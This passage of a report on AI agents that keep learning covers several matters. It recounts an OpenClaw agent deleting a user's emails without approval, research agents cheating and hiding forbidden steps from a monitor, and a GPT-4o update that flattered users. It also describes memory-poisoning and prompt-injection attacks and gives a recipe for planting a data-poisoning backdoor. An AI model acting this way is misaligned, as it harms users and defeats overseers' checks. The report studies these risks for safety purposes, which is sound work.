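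Meta has the same problem on a larger scale. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse is expensive to run and that Meta expects to make it ten times more efficient within a year. Meta would normally pay for a popular service with advertising, but it promised at launch to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising business (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). If it keeps that promise, it will need to charge users, take a commission on their purchases or wait until Muse is cheaper to run.

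So far the suppliers have dealt with high costs by rationing use and using cheaper models, and none has withdrawn its agent. That suggests they expect costs to fall faster than use grows. They may be wrong, because OpenAI plans a "background mode" in which Dots are always available, and an agent that does more also reads more, which adds to its cost.

### Lost instructions and planted ones

An agent that relies on notes can fail because a note is missing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described on X how the agent OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it filled the context window. The software then compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier text with a shorter summary that left out the instruction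 to wait. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. Afterwards the agent saved a firm rule in its memory file that it needed her approval.

HunterJay points out that compaction and memory are the same operation, since in both the model condenses what it knows for a later session. An agent that condenses its history every day has many chances to drop a particular sentence it needed to keep. Better summaries would make such accidents rarer, but keeping that sentence matters more here than the average quality of the summary.

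Outsiders can also plant instructions. In February, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a site where OpenClaw users share them, and found that 341 were malicious. Many came with setup instructions for the user to install a program that stole passwords and other data. OpenClaw's developers responded by scanning uploaded skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code. Scanning works well against known malware, but harmful instructions in ordinary English are much harder to recognise.

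The same month, Microsoft's security researchers described an attack on AI assistants' memory. They found that 31 companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction, it could favour the company weeks later, when the user asked for advice on something else. The danger from a planted instruction mostly ends with the session unless the agent keeps notes, which can carry the instruction into every later session.

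The newer products put some of the protection outside the agent's memory. According to Schenck, Muse has a separate agent, Sentinel, which helps stop it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a Dot acts, as well as rules that users can set. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that people in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Such a check still applies when the agent has lost an instruction or saved a false one, if the check does not depend on the same notes.

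These incidents did not put the public off personal agents. Muse gained its 10 million accounts and Grok Bot doubled its paid users months after the problems with OpenClaw became known, although these figures do not show how many people gave up OpenClaw itself. Requiring approval can make an agent less useful. Tapping the screen is little effort for a $300 refund, but a person who has to approve every email saves little time and may soon stop reading the requests. Suppliers therefore have to decide which actions an agent may take without approval, and a rule that required approval only for purchases would not have saved Yue's emails.

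## Leading AI laboratories: use inside the company or early release

Companies that sell personal agents pay the running costs, while their customers get most of the benefit. A laboratory that builds the most capable models can get the benefit itself by using its agents for its own research. Developers already routinely use their own models inside the company before or without releasing them publicly, a practice called internal deployment. According to Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June.

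Anthropic also has models it has not released. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers one, Model 2, which in mid-July was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic kept Model 2 internal because it was too specialised, too dangerous or likely to speed up rivals. A company could keep a learning agent internal for any of these reasons.

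### Why a laboratory may be its own best customer

Most terms of the decision rule favour internal use. The laboratory collects all the added value and pays all the serving and testing costs, so no contract has to divide them. Its agents work on related problems all day and can share one set of weights, which keeps the batches full. The weights and the company's unpublished methods stay inside the company. Experiments usually end in a score, so staff can judge much of the work. If an agent learns a bad habit, the first result is probably only a wasted experiment.

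The work itself is also valuable because faster research brings the next model sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring this effect. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year of work at Anthropic yields 1.9 years of progress at the old rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years.

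These figures are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain may be smaller in messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

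### What research agents can do

Part of a researcher's skill is choosing which experiment to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this separately from skill at writing code. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model, the model under test proposes an experiment and another agent carries it out. The model reads the results and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then compared how much chip time the two needed:

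**compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it**

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If that result carried over to a laboratory's own research, experiments that took an expert six months would take Opus 5.5 about 2.6 months on the same hardware. Including chip time, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

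The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts always had the score. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

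Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The best experts measured how much a result varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement wastes some chip time in a single project. It matters more for an agent that keeps learning, because an agent that stored every lucky result as a lesson would carry the error into later projects.

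Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on safety research. They chose ten common faults of language models, including deception and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received scores from a separate evaluator. It then began a new session, learning from notes in a memory file of what it had tried and in a forum it shared with the other four.

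Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, and one researcher working for the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training.

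Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which probably did well by luck. Still, a laboratory can use these methods without knowing whether people would have done better in a fairer comparison. In an early trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten faults.

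Agents also cheated in about 38 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the monitor that approved their code. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded these runs. A laboratory that trained its agents on such scores without catching the cheating would reward them for it, as Cursor did when Composer learned to make broken tool calls.

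The research agents' weights stayed fixed in both studies, so the results show what a laboratory gains from research agents, but not how much more it would gain if those agents kept learning from one project to the next. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still produced a better solution after 30 of their 40 chip hours, compared with 21% of runs by the older GPT-5. This is weak evidence that newer models make better use of results they have already collected, which would make a longer memory more valuable.

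### Risks of internal use

Keeping an agent inside the company protects customers from its everyday mistakes, but some harms could still reach the public. An internal agent may have access to the company's code, its computing power and the training of its next model. In its risk report, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. The laboratory would bear only part of the loss from such a catastrophe.

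Testing an agent before internal use may not be enough. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an agent could behave well in tests and adopt a harmful aim only when given an ambitious task in the real world. The agent could then influence other copies through shared files or, in future, through continual training.

Monitoring a learning agent is harder too. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and co-authors point out that an agent that learns from a monitor's scores of its work is in effect training to get past the monitor. They suggest holding back each update until the monitor has approved the output it is based on. A laboratory can enforce this when the agent runs only on its own machines, but not if it has published the weights.

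### Two forecasts

Patel expects continual learning to push laboratories towards earlier release. Once a model learns mainly from use, a laboratory that delays release by four months loses four months of learning from customers. A rival could release a slightly worse model first, improve it through millions of sessions and overtake the laboratory that waited. Patel also expects a lead to grow over time, because the best model attracts the most demanding work and the most useful feedback.

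Subramani and co-authors think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose updates are both unreadable and able to move the agent any distance from its tested version. They find it plausible that companies will keep such agents mostly inside and give access only to trusted partners with hard research problems. The public would get snapshots, which are tested, frozen checkpoints of the internal agent. The company would release new snapshots as often as it could test them, and customers could replace their old snapshot with each new one.

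These forecasts are partly compatible, because Patel predicts when companies will release their best models and Subramani and co-authors predict what the companies will release. A company could release a frozen snapshot every month and, as Cursor did with Composer, train the next one on customers' sessions, if the customers agreed. The company would get much of the experience that Patel thinks it needs without letting the public version change unsupervised.

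The remaining disagreement is mainly about which experience is most valuable. A laboratory's own staff can set excellent tasks for an agent that does AI research and judge its answers, but they can teach it much less about hospital billing or building sites. A laboratory that expects to earn most of its money from general office work therefore has more reason to release early than one that puts faster research first.

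The forecasts also depend on whether agents can learn enough from notes. Subramani and co-authors are more confident in their forecasts if readable notes let agents do most office jobs, since companies could then sell useful learning agents without taking the larger risk. They accept that some of the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research, may still need unlimited changes to the weights. If Patel is right that agents cannot learn a whole job from notes, customers will want the kind of agent that Subramani and co-authors expect companies to withhold.

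Subramani and co-authors make their forecast conditional on regulators not pressing companies to narrow the gap between internal and public models, and on open-weight developers not pressuring companies into releasing agents with unlimited updates. They expect someone to release an open-weight agent with unlimited updates once continual learning is widespread. If it were much more capable than agents with limited updates, companies that would have preferred to hold back might release theirs too.

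Once people have downloaded open weights, the developer cannot recall them, stop others from changing them or test each new version. The developer also doesn't automatically learn from users, because firms that retrain their own copies keep the lessons separate unless they agree to share them. A rival whose open-weight model is good at launch could therefore force leading laboratories to release early, but the rival would have less of the self-reinforcing advantage that Patel describes.

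For now, such rivals seem to be behind at planning research. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted their trend only to models at the frontier when released, which excluded the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5 (the open-weight base of Composer 2).

### The race as a two-firm game

Suppose two equally strong laboratories finish a learning agent on the same day. Each can release it at once, or use it only internally for four months while finishing its tests. If both wait, each earns $1 billion. If only one releases, it gains $300 million from extra customers and their feedback, while the other loses $600 million from lost sales and the expense of catching up. If both release, neither gains an advantage over the other. Each laboratory that releases early also has an expected loss from faults that further testing would have caught.

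The table shows one firm's earnings, in millions of dollars, for three sizes of that expected loss. All the figures are invented.

| What the two firms do | Expected loss of $200 million | Expected loss of $500 million | Expected loss of $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| This firm releases, its rival waits | 1,100 | 800 | 600 |
| This firm waits, its rival releases | 400 | 400 | 400 |
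| Both release | 800 | 500 | 300 |

If the expected loss is $200 million, each firm earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release and earn $800 million each, although each would earn more if both waited.

At $500 million, neither firm gains by releasing while the other waits, because it would earn $800 million instead of $1 billion. But a firm that expects its rival to release will also release, because it would then earn $500 million instead of $400 million. The outcome therefore depends on whether each firm trusts the other to wait. At $700 million, both firms wait, whatever they expect the other to do.

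The expected loss here includes only the part the firm bears. If the full loss were $1 billion, a firm that bore 20% of it would release early, while one that bore 70% would wait. Society could therefore slow the race without bans by making laboratories pay for more of the harm they cause.

Faster testing would also help. If tests took one month instead of four, and the advantage of releasing first shrank in proportion, the early firm would gain $75 million and its rival would lose $150 million. Both amounts are below the $200 million expected loss in the first column, so each firm would wait, whatever it expected the other to do. This supports frequent snapshots, but only if the shorter tests find the same faults.

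Laboratories also face this choice again with each new model. In the first column, a firm that stops waiting while its rival waits gains $100 million once. If its rival then stops waiting too, both firms earn $200 million less in every later round. Waiting is stable if the chance of another round is always above one in three, but only if each firm can see what the other is doing and the first round does not decide the race. If Patel is right that a lead helps a firm get further ahead, the threat of retaliation is a much weaker deterrent.

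The strength of open-weight models matters more than their existence. If an open-weight developer releases regardless of what the others do, the first two rows of the table no longer apply. A laboratory then earns $400 million by waiting, so it waits only if its expected loss from early release is above $600 million. If the open model were weak and waiting cost only $150 million, the laboratory would wait if its expected loss were above $150 million.

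### Proposals to slow the race

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the game, such tools would help if they let each side check that the other was waiting. Checking matters particularly for internal use, because a rival can see a public release but not an agent running in another company's data centre.

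Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing and promised that Anthropic would take it without waiting for others. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had backed his September call.

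In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period applies to the use that is worth most to a laboratory. Suppose the present model lets a laboratory do research at twice its old pace, and the new model would let it work at three times that old pace. In 90 days, the laboratory would make what used to be six months of progress with the present model, or nine with the new one. Once it could use the new model, it would make up the three-month difference in one month, so the 90-day wait would delay it by about 30 days. A 60-day wait would delay it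 by about 20.

A month's wait would do a laboratory little harm if every competitor also waited, but a laboratory that waited alone would fall a month behind. This is why Amodei wants a law and not just a promise. However, an American law might not bind a foreign rival, which would then gain the month. If customers could use the new model during the wait, the laboratory would have a reason to release it sooner, because sales would be the model's main use in those weeks. Other AI developers might then buy access and use the model in their own research while the company that built it was still waiting.

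David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a young company can, and a compulsory wait could keep the leading companies in their current order. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Sacks's objection would be more convincing if the final rules placed the same costs on small developers than if they exempted them.

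Patel objects to committing to any safety regime now, because nobody knows what learning systems will look like even a year from now. If the government does want evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single check before release. Regular inspections could also cover agents that the company uses only internally.

### How well outsiders can judge internal use

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available evidence on whether such inspections would work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

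Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capability is weaker for an agent that gets better with use. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

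Access has improved since then. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026). The company gave them equipment and office space and has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

A laboratory can redact evidence from an outside assessment of how it uses agents internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may well be true, since a description of how agents accelerate research would help a competitor do the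 same. The value of internal use therefore gives a laboratory a reason to hide how that use works. METR could report its conclusions and the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers cannot check its reasoning.

Anthropic's risk report also expressed more certainty in its public version than in its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, and also found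 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and its eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny adds that METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

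METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges's point about authority remains. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Other laboratories have had less scrutiny of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a one-month pilot on the risks of agents used inside their companies. If one of them began continuously training an agent on its own staff's work, the public might not learn of it until a snapshot went on sale.

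## Tay and the 2025 ChatGPT update: learning the wrong thing from users

A company decides what a learning agent learns from while it keeps the agent in-house, but users decide much of it after release. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a better example of users corrupting a learning system than the standard one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, partly because OpenAI had trained it on their approval. Tay became abusive on its first day in 2016, but much of the abuse involved no learning.

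### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation and told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Microsoft had some reason for confidence because its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, was already talking to 15 million people.

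Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it was "deeply sorry" and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability.

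The Verge searched Tay's tweets for *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and found that many of the worst came from users writing "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever they wrote next. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory could do the same. The strongest case against the popular story that Tay learned to be offensive from users is *Repeat After Me* (2016), on the security blog flyingpenguin. It analyzes tens of thousands of tweets and reports that the offensive ones were "almost always" dictation. It cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who worked backwards from Tay's replies and concluded that Microsoft had left an old repeat function in a set of ready-made chatbot rules.

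Users did not dictate some of the offensive tweets, though. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cult" and also posted "i love feminism now". Tay could have picked up such phrases from that day's conversations or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. To find out, Microsoft would have had to ask the original and withdrawn versions the same questions.

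Microsoft also changed its explanation. It first said that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns". In a later statement, quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which better fits the idea that Tay was repeating what users wrote. Repetition therefore explains many of the tweets, and learning may explain some of the rest.

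The decision rule counts only the extra harm that learning causes, so it excludes much of the harm Tay did. The chatbot would have embarrassed Microsoft even with learning switched off, because it let strangers publish unchecked text under the company's name.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had given the model several major updates since its launch a year earlier, and on 24 and 25 April it released another, which made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

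OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

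Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If OpenAI adds only one of the new signals, the frank answer still scores 1 point higher overall. If it adds both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training makes flattery more common.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. In a live trial, a small group of users liked the new version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that they were also more likely to return to it daily. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly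 off. OpenAI chose the test and trial results over these impressions and released the update.

Accounts of that warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it admitted. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

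Users complained as soon as they got the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Why a batch update still matters

OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals for the GPT-4o update, trained the new version and approved its release. But the model learned part of its behaviour from users' reactions, as Cursor's Composer did when it learned to game its reward. An agent that updated itself on the same reactions would also be rewarded for flattery, and people would have fewer chances to intervene.

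OpenAI's testers had time to object before the release, although the company overruled them. A loop as fast as Cursor's would leave little time for objections. The flattering version was in use for about four days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. At five hours per version, Cursor would release about 19 versions in that time, each trained on users' responses to the one before. If users kept rewarding flattery, each version could be slightly more flattering than the last, perhaps without any single change being large enough to provoke complaints.

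OpenAI also had an earlier checkpoint to return to, but that version was too flattering as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that retrains continuously would face the same choice more often.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that this was common. A personal agent whose notes recorded that its owner liked praise could learn to flatter without any change to its weights.

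### Embarrassment and harm to users

Both failures embarrassed the companies, but embarrassment at least appears quickly, which helps a developer. Users posted screenshots of Tay's tweets and ChatGPT's flattery within hours, and both companies acted within days.

Harm to vulnerable users is much harder to see. In March 2025, before the April update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of the families sued OpenAI. The April update cannot explain most of this harm, because it lasted only days, while the flattering March version remained the default until August.

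The number of cases also doesn't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but some of them would have been ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean that heavy use harms people, or that unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

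The main difficulty for a learning agent is that people in this position may not complain. Someone who believes the chatbot has revealed a secret about the universe is likely to click thumbs-up and return the next day. That person would count as a satisfied user in the live trial, and training on the result would reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI also wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, so it had no other measurement to weigh against the approval.

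### Anger when a model changes

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. When it became the default in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most accounts at once, and thousands of users protested, many using the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

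*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest against GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to refer to users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people were angry but can't be used to estimate how many were.

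The protest put OpenAI in a difficult position, because these users missed, among other things, the warmth that had caused trouble in April. Both the flattery and its removal had damaged the company's reputation, though with different groups. In October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and ChatGPT began to offer a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that more AI companies seemed to be making their chatbots more personable again that autumn. Reputation is therefore an unreliable check on what a model learns from its users, since many of them like what it has learned.

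Business customers have a more practical reason to dislike change. Suppose the building company's agent handles 475 of 500 test invoices correctly, and a new version handles 480. The new version may have fixed 20 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. The company's clerks know where the old errors occur and check for them, but nobody is looking for the new ones, so the more accurate version could cause more trouble for a while.

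Many firms therefore fix, or "pin", a model version. OpenAI has offered developers both dated snapshots of GPT-4o, which do not change, and "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. In November 2026, OpenAI used its *Changelog* to invite developers to test the regularly updated "chat-latest", but recommended the GPT-6.2 models for finished products. When OpenAI did not offer a dated version of GPT-5's chat model, developers asked for one in the forum thread *Feature Request*. One wanted to publish research that others could reproduce. Another had found through trial and error that only this version did the job, but could not pin it.

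A customer cannot pin an agent's weights and also have them updated from each day's work. It can pin them for a few months at a time, or keep them fixed and let the agent learn through notes. Either way, the supplier has to keep old versions running, which costs more as customers use a wider range of versions. Firms that have built careful checks around an agent have the most to lose from an unexpected change, so they may be the slowest to accept an agent that changes by itself.

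### Whether the damage lasted

ChatGPT kept growing despite the flattery and the August protest, from 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update to 800 million that autumn, though it might have grown faster without them. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company was apparently more worried about seeming cold than about any lingering embarrassment from April.

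The protesters were persistent but few. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. But when OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would permanently retire GPT-4o, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because it leaves out people who wanted GPT-4o but whose plans did not include it. Still, losing all of these users would have been a small loss for OpenAI compared with its growth over the previous year.

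Tay's failure did not stop Microsoft from releasing more chatbots. Tay was a free research project, so Microsoft had no sales to lose. It released a successor, Zo, nine months later. In 2023 the company added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and was embarrassed again when the chatbot threatened users and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him.

The effect on release practice is clearer, though incomplete. After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when metrics looked good, and to announce even subtle changes. Three months later it removed GPT-4o without a transition period. Wu notes that in September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026,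 it gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice. It gives more time to customers who build their work around a model. Developers who used chatgpt-4o-latest got three months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large customers a limited period with some older models.

### Poisoned training data

Tay's abusers wanted an audience, so Microsoft found out about them quickly. A more careful attacker would plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers can do this by poisoning the training data, which they can supply themselves if an agent trains on its users' work.

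Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison, though developers would expect it to have a diluting effect. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

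The clean lists work as a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training can link German to either, and it tends to choose the task. The clean data contains the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

**share of the trait learned = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))**

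Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit about 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises transmission to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, the same clean data raises transmission to 25%, so an attacker still needs a certain number of poisoned examples.

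The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained the model on examples of reward hacking that all carried an unusual instruction to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under the unusual instruction but was 4.5% under an ordinary one. A developer who tested the effect of the reward-hacking examples alone, or tested the final model without the unusual instruction, would have found almost no sign of the problem.

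This matters for learning agents because most users are honest and do similar work, so they provide the contrast without the attacker having to. Suppose a supplier of invoice agents retrains one shared model on all its customers' work. A criminal opens an account and submits hundreds of cases designed to make the agent approve one company's invoices without a matching order. That company's name is the trigger, and the other customers' ordinary invoices teach the model to skip the matching order only when that name appears.

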